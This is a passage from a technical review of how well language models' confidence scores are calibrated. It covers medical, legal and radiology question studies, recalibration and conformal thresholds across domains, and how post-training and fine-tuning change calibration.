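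Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, and a model whose answers fell into several bins would have a higher one. The figure for skin is therefore close to the lowest the test could detect. The figure for preventive medicine is too high to be due to chance alone, although picking out the worst of 20 specialties probably exaggerates it somewhat.

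This difference may be due to difficulty rather than topic. The models were most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, so the hard-easy effect would produce the same result. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that preventive medicine may also have more debatable answer keys. To show that topic matters, a study would have to compare specialties on questions that are equally difficult for the model.

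The same study contains some of the best evidence that large models can remain reasonably calibrated on specialist material. Averaged over the specialties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found similar results using a different prompt on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.040 and was slightly underconfident, with a mean confidence of 80.9% and an accuracy of 82.8%. The older GPT-4o was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.119, close to the 0.127 that Boie and colleagues found.

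High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model in the study by Boie and colleagues, at 90.4%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094. A model can have an ECE of 0.10 because it is underconfident, as a model with 85% stated confidence and 95% accuracy would be. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken in interpreting an ECE of 0.10 as meaning that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong.

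In *Mind the Gap* (2025; published at EACL, March 2026), Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven medical specialties. They measured confidence mainly by semantic entropy, which here meant how widely ten sampled answers were spread over the options. Calibration and ranking quality both varied with the specialty and with the type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment.

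The results also show that difficulty doesn't fully explain calibration. On paediatric questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, yet the Llama model was better calibrated, though the difference was only borderline significant. On speech and language pathology, every model scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Most of these models scored above 70% on the other less common specialties. Such poor results from every model may reflect faults in the questions or the answer key as much as the difficulty of the subject, so a deployer should look at some of the questions before attributing the low scores to the models.

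Results for earlier models are less encouraging, but are now mainly of historical interest. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 US medical licensing exam questions. The models typically stated confidence of 90% or more, whether they were right or wrong. Even then, the largest models did much better, with a calibration error below 10% for GPT-4o compared with over 40% for the small model Phi-3-Mini.

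Those researchers also tested exams from other countries. Phi-3-Mini's token confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on questions from mainland China than on the US questions, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that small models had seen too little Chinese text in training. Within the US exam, however, token confidence ranked answers about equally well on basic science and clinical knowledge. A change of topic can therefore be harmless, at least for ranking, when the language and style of exam stay the same.

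Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models of a similar age on licensing exam questions in five specialties. Mean confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues found that all their models, including GPT-4o, tended towards overconfidence. The prompts may explain the disagreement, since Omar and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options, adding up to 100, while Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number.

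### Radiology reports

Exam questions have one short answer, but patients and staff often ask for explanations. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) used a language model to fill in question templates, producing 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real radiology reports. Three older models, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question with and without the patient's details and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the 12,000 answers, counting partly correct or incomplete ones as failures. Its grades matched a radiologist panel's on 90.5% of the 1,200 answers the panel reviewed.

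GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a confidence of 9 out of 10. It was right on more than 97% of questions about the meaning of terms, but on only 62.3% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was. A hospital that tested the model mainly on terminology would conclude that 9 out of 10 was a cautious score, but more than a third of the model's answers about diagnostic certainty would be inadequate.

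Shin and colleagues emphasise that 88.4% of the most serious errors had a confidence of 8 or more, but so did nearly all the answers, including the correct ones. Their published rates imply that GPT-4o mini gave 8 or more to over 99% of its answers, so a similar percentage of its errors would have such scores even if the scores contained no information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave less than 8 to only about 3% of its answers, but to 10 of its 26 serious errors. Its low scores were therefore a useful warning, although they were too rare to catch most errors.

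They describe these findings as a "calibration deficit", but they mostly measured how well the confidence scores ranked answers, and the correlation was at most 0.124. The study never defined a score of 9 out of 10 as a 90% chance of being correct, so it can't give an ordinary calibration error. In practice, a threshold of 8 would have sent hardly any answers to a person for checking.

### Questions with no right answer among the options

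Most exam questions include a correct option. In practice, a nurse may ask a model for the intravenous dose of a drug that comes only as tablets, or a lawyer may ask it for a precedent that doesn't exist. Calibration results from ordinary exams don't show whether a model's confidence is reliable on such questions. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing an option with "none of the above" could worsen the calibration of models that did well on standard questions.

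Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, examined this problem in law using the 5,314 test questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case but omits the description of that case's holding (what the court decided). The model has to pick the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is correct, and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case.

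In an October 2026 pilot, GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 of these questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the correct holding was missing, it still picked one of the other holdings 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Its ECE over the whole pilot was 0.29. On the same questions, two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08. Including questions without a right answer therefore doesn't make poor calibration inevitable.

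The pilot doesn't report a separate ECE for the ordinary questions, so it doesn't directly show how much of the 0.29 came from missing answers rather than the legal material. The main study allows a rough estimate. GPT-6 Luna answered 77.6% of the original questions correctly, and 62.1% after the change. If its stated confidence was about 91% on both sets, it would be overconfident by 13 points on the original questions and by 29 on the changed set. A little under half of the error would then come from ordinary legal questions and the rest from the missing holdings. This estimate assumes constant confidence, and the pilot and the main study used different prompts.

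In the main study, which did not ask language models for their confidence, six ordinary language models from several suppliers picked a holding in 38% to 86% of cases where none was correct. Demir used a low reasoning setting for the models that could reason, so they might do better with more reasoning. The most cautious decision model, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of these cases, but it declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. A law firm would have to decide whether fewer wrong citations were worth the extra checking.

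The pilot also found that GPT-6 Luna's confidence, though far too high, still helped to separate good answers from bad ones. When Demir treated every answer with a confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, the model's wrong picks fell to about the level achieved by using a decision model as a check. Demir notes that finding such a threshold requires questions with known answers. The threshold may not work on other questions, and the same is true of recalibration maps, which convert raw confidence into corrected probabilities.

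Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested the same models on two versions of the same 500 medical questions. In the second version, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 19.2%, while its mean confidence fell only from 80.9% to 69.1%. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600. Because the subject matter was identical, neither a change of topic nor a lack of general medical knowledge can explain the increase.

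The wording of the new option may have made the result worse. The questions still contained all the information needed to answer them and lacked only the right option, so a model that could work out the answer had some reason to reject the claim that the information was insufficient. This may be one reason GPT-5 chose the new option less often than the less accurate GPT-4o, which chose it 38.2% of the time. Demir's wording, "None of the listed holdings", avoids this problem.

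Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried to imitate incomplete cases by adding warnings that some clinical details might be missing or ambiguous, but they didn't remove any details. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence stayed at about 80%. They regard the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions were just as answerable as before, so a large drop would have made the model underconfident. To test how models handle incomplete cases, researchers would need to remove facts that the answer depends on, such as the patient's weight or kidney function.

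The effect of missing answers on a hospital depends on how often they occur, and can be estimated with the same formula for a mix of questions. With GPT-5's figures, if 5% of questions had no right option, mean confidence would exceed accuracy by less than one point. If 20% had none, mean confidence would be 8.5 points too high, and wrong answers with a confidence above 0.80 would make up 6.4% of all questions, compared with 3.4% when every question has a right option. These figures come from multiple-choice questions and may differ for typed ones. Before using such a calculation, the hospital would have to count how many questions in a sample from its nurses have no correct answer as asked.

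## Whether a correction or threshold set in one domain works in another

A hospital that finds its assistant overconfident can correct the confidence scores or change the threshold. Both require graded answers, and a developer or vendor may already have thousands from another domain. If a correction fitted on those answers also worked on the wards, the hospital's pharmacists would have much less grading to do.

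### Fitting a recalibration map

To fit a recalibration map, someone grades a set of answers as right or wrong and picks the map whose corrected scores best match the grades. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give the formulas for two common maps. Both use the log-odds of a score s, logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and the function σ, which turns log-odds back into a probability:

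temperature scaling: corrected score = σ(logit(s) ÷ T)

Platt scaling: corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. A score of 0.50 stays the same for any T, so temperature scaling can only move scores towards 0.50 or away from it. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and can also move all the scores up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, 0.95 becomes 0.73 and 0.50 becomes 0.38. Fitting means finding the values of T, or of a and b, that give the highest probability to the grades people assigned.

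Histogram binning sorts the graded answers into bins by raw score and replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy, without using a formula. If 200 answers scored between 0.9 and 1.0 and 150 of them were right, every later score in that range becomes 0.75.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, and neither does Platt scaling when its slope is positive. AUROC depends only on that order, so it can't be used to test whether either correction works in a new domain.

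All three maps record how often answers with a given raw score were right in the graded set. They work in another domain only if answers with that score are right equally often there, and a different mix of questions alone can change that rate.

### Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

A deployer may not need accurate probabilities for every answer, as long as few of the displayed answers are wrong. Conformal risk control sets a threshold with this aim. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use this version:

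1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among displayed answers, such as 10%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
2. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, count the graded answers that clear it and how many of those are wrong.
3. From the two counts, calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most 10%. If there is none, display nothing.

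Suppose 200 graded answers clear a threshold of 0.80 and 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9.5%, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. With 13 wrong answers, the limit is about 10.1% and the threshold fails. A sample of 25 answers is too small to pass even with no errors, because the limit is 11.3%. It takes at least 29 answers, all correct, to get the limit below 10%.

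The guarantee assumes that the graded answers and the later ones come from the same distribution, but the calculation doesn't test whether they do. A hospital can therefore run all four steps correctly on a vendor's exam questions and get a threshold whose guarantee applies only to exam questions.

### Twelve transfers between four benchmarks

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested what happens when the distribution changes. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered questions from MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions without answer options. The confidence signal was P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The researchers fitted maps on each benchmark, froze them and applied them to the other three.

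The table gives the Brier scores for histogram binning, where lower is better.

| Tested on (accuracy) | Uncorrected | Map from MMLU | Map from MMLU-Pro | Map from TriviaQA | Map from PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.195 | 0.439 |
| MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 0.255 | 0.461 |
| TriviaQA (62%) | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| PopQA (21%) | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.242 | 0.148 |

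Seven of the twelve transfers improved on the uncorrected scores and five made them worse. All five involved PopQA.

Differences in accuracy explain most of this pattern. A constant confidence of 83% on MMLU would have a Brier score of 0.139, so the map fitted on MMLU, which scored 0.137, did little more than match average confidence to average accuracy. The PopQA map was fitted to an average accuracy of 21%. Giving every MMLU answer 21% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.526, not far above the 0.439 that the PopQA map actually scored on MMLU. MMLU and MMLU-Pro differ by only 8 points in accuracy, so a map fitted on either works nearly as well on the other.

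A correction fitted on an easy benchmark makes the model overconfident on hard questions, and one fitted on a hard benchmark makes it underconfident on easy questions.

### When a borrowed map helps

A calibration map fitted in one domain can help in another if the model errs in the same direction in both. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), maps fitted on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard for both models tested. Maps fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. A likely reason is that the GSM8K maps corrected too little for GSMHard, which still helped, while the GSMHard maps corrected too much for GSM8K.

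*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a Platt map fitted on another domain sometimes did better than one fitted on the target domain. This happened when the model's calibration error in the target domain was too small to fit a reliable correction and the other domain had a larger error in the same direction. A deployer can't know that the direction is the same without grading some answers from the target domain.

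Changes in how people type can also make a calibration map less effective. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same questions in capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the normal text reduced the ECE to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitals reduced it to 0.116. The map fitted on normal text therefore achieved 63% of the improvement achieved by the map fitted on capitals. For a second, fine-tuned model, it achieved only 38%.

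More elaborate confidence predictors, trained on a model's internal activations, have given mixed results in new domains, so they still need to be tested there. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when predictors moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, a learned companion called CoCal stayed well calibrated when it moved from mathematics to factual questions, but it transferred less consistently to models that had been further trained to reason about their own confidence.

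### Calibration within groups

When one correction map is applied to every question, scores can be calibrated on average but too high for some kinds of question and too low for others. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires scores to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups, which may overlap. A common algorithm finds the combination of group and score where correcting the gap between confidence and accuracy would help most, replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining gaps are small.

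This protects against a change in the mix of groups. In the earlier example of routine and specialist questions, a map multicalibrated for both would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.98 for routine questions and 0.70 for specialist ones, and both scores would stay accurate whatever the mix. Like reweighting, multicalibration doesn't help when a kind of question belongs to no group or when accuracy changes within a group.

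Fedorova and colleagues compared two ways of forming groups. One used topics found by clustering the questions. The other used ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or treated several answers as plausible. A second model answered these from the reasoning text alone.

The reasoning contained information about accuracy that the topic did not. Among computer security answers with a topic-corrected score between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%, so as a group they looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest.

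Groups based on reasoning also transferred much better, as these Brier scores show:

| Fitted on → tested on | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 |

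Reasoning groups improved on the uncorrected scores in eleven of the twelve transfers. Adding topic groups usually made the transfer worse. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one benchmark may fit another's questions poorly, while a criterion such as "does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same thing in both.

The transferred scores could still be far from accurate. After the transfer from MMLU to PopQA with reasoning groups, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy within a topic was about 38 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a topic map fitted on PopQA itself. The method also requires the model's reasoning text, which some commercial interfaces hide or only summarise. All the results come from one small model, so they don't show how well the same ten questions would work on a larger one.

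### Thresholds under a new mix or in a new domain

Salem and colleagues tested thresholds on three small open models and 1,172 school science questions, allowing an error rate of 10% among displayed answers. Even with no shift, 9% to 11% of trials exceeded that rate, more than the intended 5%. One probable cause is that the method picks the most permissive of 100 thresholds, but the upper limit is strictly valid only for a threshold chosen in advance.

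They then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and tested it on a set in which half were hard and 17% easy. Violations rose to 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. The researchers had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have produced part of the effect. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, violations still occurred in 31% to 39% of trials.

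The 47% is the share of trials that exceeded the limit, often only slightly. Qwen's mean error rate was 9.9% under the shift, up from 7.0% without it. In a more extreme shift, where the threshold was set only on easy questions, Qwen's error rate on hard ones was 23.3%, with difficulty again defined by another model.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama when the mix of questions changed, but much of that benefit came from displaying fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues adjusted a single threshold to display as many answers as their grouped method did, the single threshold protected the hard questions about as well in most tests. However, the grouped method finds a cautious setting automatically.

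A threshold set on one benchmark was often useless on another. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma answered none of the science questions, and Llama answered 28.8%, compared with 69.5% when its threshold was set on those questions. Grading new science questions solved the problem for Llama, which answered 27.7% with a threshold set on 50 graded questions, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. Pooling the new grades with the old MMLU-Pro ones helped only when there were 50 or fewer new grades. With 500, Llama answered only 41.7% because the old grades kept the pooled threshold too strict.

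Natural Questions and TriviaQA are both sets of factual questions without answer options. When the threshold was transferred from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the models answered nothing. They also answered nothing when the threshold came from TriviaQA grades alone, so the incompatible domains to which Salem and colleagues attribute the result can't be the whole explanation. The models probably made too many mistakes, or their scores separated right from wrong answers too poorly, for any threshold to meet the 10% limit.

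### Whether an accuracy gap can certify a transfer

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a map from one domain works in another where the model is about equally accurate, as a deployer might assume. They studied thirteen LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The study covered eight domains and 1,176 transfers of a map from one domain to another.

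A difference in accuracy between domains can prove that a correction has failed to transfer. If corrected confidence averages 80% in the new domain but only 50% of answers are right, the calibration error is at least 30 percentage points. But if mean confidence has also fallen to 50%, the same drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the transfer failed.

Equal accuracy in two domains doesn't prove that a correction or threshold set in one works in the other. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the first domain, these scores are perfectly calibrated, so accuracy is 50%. The second domain has the same scores, but answers at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers at 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is still 50%, but every score is 50 percentage points away from the actual rate of correct answers.

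The accuracy gap was also a poor predictor in practice of how a transferred Platt map changed the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers for the judges to grade. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects a map if the accuracy gap is enough to prove it bad. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the test detected only 13% of the bad transfers.

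Measuring accuracy in the new domain requires graded answers, which can instead be used to fit a map. Afrin and Shihab used just 16 per domain for this and counted how often each method made the Brier score worse than leaving the scores alone:

| Map | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another domain | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all the other domains together | 17% |
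| Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new domain | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 answers from the new domain | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transfers better across domains because it has only one number to fit and can't shift all the scores in one direction. These judges were also easy to improve, since their mean Brier score before correction was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time.

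Platt scaling fitted in another domain was riskier for judges that started with better scores. For four stronger open models, it made scores worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 graded answers from the target domain lowered it by the same amount. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy, but fitting on answers from the target domain worked better in every group of judges.

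### One predictor applied to ten agents

A correction can also fail when the questions stay the same and the model changes. Cao (2026) studied a program that monitors a coding agent and predicts whether it will succeed, in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*. Once the prediction reaches 95% confidence, the run can stop early to save money. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, then repeated this for all ten on the same 500 programming tasks.

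In the pooled results, confidence in predictions of success was only 1.9 points too high. But for one agent, gpt-5-mini, the predictor was about 97% confident when it predicted success and right only 78% of the time. Predictions of failure for another agent, claude-opus-4.6, were also overconfident, by 11 points.

Part of such a gap could arise because agents have different success rates. Cao adjusted for this using the actual outcomes, which a deployer wouldn't have in advance. Overconfidence of about 14 points remained for gpt-5-mini and 11 for claude-opus-4.6, and it persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

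Cao found no general failure across agents. When one predictor scored two new agents, the median difference between their adjusted errors was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Cao could not confirm the two large errors on a second benchmark, because it produced no success predictions for gpt-5-mini and only 45 failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6. The study still supports checking each agent separately, because the pooled figure did not reveal the problem with gpt-5-mini.

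### Methods meant to survive a change of domain

Some methods give extra weight to the graded examples that most resemble the new questions. Researchers have applied this weighting to recalibration maps and to conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The weighting is valid if the two domains overlap and a given question has the same chance of a right answer in both.

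Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights would work under those conditions, and in an artificial test estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On their real domains, the score was 0.362 with and without weighting. A simple classifier could tell the two domains' texts apart almost perfectly, so there were hardly any similar examples to give more weight to. In the test by Salem and colleagues, weighting did raise the share of science questions that Llama answered, from 28.8% to 37.8%, but Llama reached 70.4% with 500 local grades.

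Agreement-based calibration does not require graded answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each question twice and record whether the answers match. They then fit a map from the model's confidence score to the rate of agreement. In use, the model answers only once, and the map converts its score to an expected rate of agreement. This assumes that a model's two answers match about as often as its answers are right.

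When the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, this worked well. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and task, the ECE fell from 0.197 for token confidence to 0.069, while a version fitted on graded answers reached 0.051. Zollo and colleagues also tested a variant that first learns a better score from the model's internal state. Both variants did less well when the domain changed, as these ECE figures show:

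| Change between fitting and testing | Token confidence | Agreement map on token confidence | Agreement map on learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages, maths problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Different maths datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Different question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The simple map made calibration worse when moved from one maths dataset to another. The learned score did better, but an error of 0.157 is still large for a hospital. Zollo and colleagues note that their mathematical guarantee doesn't apply after such a shift, and that even without a shift it covers agreement, not correctness.

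The method appeals to deployers mainly because a hospital could refit the map on its own ungraded questions instead of transferring one from another domain. But if the model has learned an outdated dose and repeats it every time, its answers will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit on methods that don't use graded answers. Suppose two hospitals have identical questions and scores, but the answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any such method must make the same correction in both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

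### How a failed transfer shows in use

A threshold that is too strict is easy to notice because the assistant displays few answers and the pharmacist's queue grows. This would have happened with Qwen and Gemma after the move from MMLU-Pro. Afrin and Shihab saw a milder version when they fitted a Platt map on other domains and kept a fixed threshold of 0.50. The share of cases accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The queue can also grow because the questions have become harder and the assistant is right to pass them on, so someone has to grade some of the rejected answers to find out whether the threshold is too strict.

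When a threshold is too permissive, the assistant may display the usual share of answers with the usual scores, even though more of them are wrong. Monitoring the scores can reveal that the questions have changed, but in the example with scores of 0.25 and 0.75, the scores stayed the same while calibration collapsed. Pharmacists may not notice either, because they see only the questions that the assistant passes to them. To find these errors, the hospital has to grade a sample of the displayed answers.

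## What fine-tuning does to calibration

The developer's post-training and the vendor's fine-tuning both change the weights of the model behind the medicines assistant, so the model can give the same answer with a different confidence score. The effect depends on what the training is for. A developer's post-training tends to make a model overconfident, while a vendor's fine-tuning can raise or lower its scores. Training aimed at the confidence scores usually improves them, but less on subjects the training didn't cover.

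### Why post-training raises confidence

Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and the penalty is larger when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. If a passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70.

Instruction tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, trains the model on one approved reply to each request. Nothing in the data indicates that other replies might also be right, so training pushes the probability of the approved reply towards 1.

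Preference training makes a model more likely to give the replies people prefer. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time. A model trained only to win such comparisons would do best by always giving A, so training would push its probability of giving A towards 1 rather than 0.60. Researchers call this preference collapse. They have also found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right.

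*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the combined effect on six open models whose developers released both the base and post-trained versions. It used MMLU questions and the probabilities of the option letters. It also tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The table shows each version's ECE.

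| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat template added another 0.027 to the ECE, so most of the increase came from the training. In each model family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one. These figures cover all four answer choices for each question, as OpenAI's GPT-4 plots did, so they may understate the error in the answers a user would see.

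Post-training also worsens calibration when models write their own answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 on trivia questions, using average token probability as the measure of confidence. The base version was better calibrated in all three families. Olmo's developers also release a version from after each stage of post-training, and all of these were worse calibrated than the base model.

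Tan and colleagues correct a post-trained model's confidence by replacing it with the average probability that the base model gives to the tokens in the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031 without any graded answers. On Natural Questions, the ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, while temperature scaling fitted on graded answers reached 0.046. The base model's probabilities are therefore not reliable on every set of questions. The method also requires the base model's weights, which the makers of commercial models rarely release.

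Developers usually train reasoning models further, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 10%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way on maths problems. The ECE of the model's stated confidence stayed at about 0.21 on new maths problems but rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AUROC was 0.50 on both, so the model's confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

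Post-training doesn't make every released assistant badly overconfident. GPT-5, for example, was reasonably well calibrated on medical exam questions. Its developer may have trained it for calibration, or its calibration errors may happen to be small on such questions. A customer can't tell which without measuring calibration on other questions.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Post-trained models also rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

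On average across the six models, confidence in answers was higher when they appeared in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". For stated percentages, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

A vendor can use this without retraining the model by copying the assistant's answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence score. In these tests, that lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on the signal. But the tests presented all four options for every question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in general was likely to help. Most of the answers a hospital's assistant displays are right. Taking 18 points off their scores could correct an overconfident model or make a well-calibrated one underconfident,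 so the vendor would have to test the method on graded answers from its own product.

### Ordinary fine-tuning by an integrator

A vendor usually fine-tunes a model to improve its answers, and any change to the scores is a side effect. The vendor collects questions with good replies and trains the model to reproduce those replies, often in several passes through the data, called epochs.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports how fine-tuning affects twelve confidence scores based on token probabilities, agreement among samples, or both. The researchers fine-tuned six open models with up to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and solving school maths problems. Across the 216 combinations of score, model and task, the scores got worse in 112 (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

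The study describes these as changes in calibration, but it measures only ranking. Its measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, the researchers reject outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and average the quality of the remaining outputs over all the steps. They then compare that average with the results of a random order and of an ideal order, in which the worst outputs go first:

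PRR = (average for the model's order − average for a random order) ÷ (average for the ideal order − average for a random order)

For the hospital's ten graded answers, the averages are 0.74 for the model's order, 0.60 for a random one and 0.89 for the ideal one. The model's order therefore gains 0.14 over random and the ideal order gains 0.29, which gives a PRR of 0.14 ÷ 0.29, or 0.48. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so fine-tuning could make a model badly overconfident without changing its PRR. The researchers chose PRR because translation quality is a matter of degree, while ECE requires answers that are either right or wrong.

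The near-even split between better and worse may also be misleading, because some of the twelve scores may have been counted backwards. One of them, average token entropy, is high when the model is uncertain. Its published results are nearly the opposite of those for average token probability. For the small model BART on passage questions, the PRR rose by 0.626 for token probability and fell by 0.638 for entropy. This would happen if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence. Several other scores show the same reversed pattern, and counting some scores backwards would push any result towards an even split. Taken alone, average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of its five declines were in maths.

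The evidence of harm is also weaker in the study's second comparison. Some of the models could barely do the tasks before fine-tuning, so the researchers also compared the first epoch with the last. The scores got worse in 110 of the 216 combinations, but the change was statistically significant in only two of them.

In the study's more detailed results, the PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the score that ranked outputs best in early epochs was not always the best later. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations. If a vendor tests one version of its model and releases another trained for an epoch longer, its test results may therefore no longer apply.

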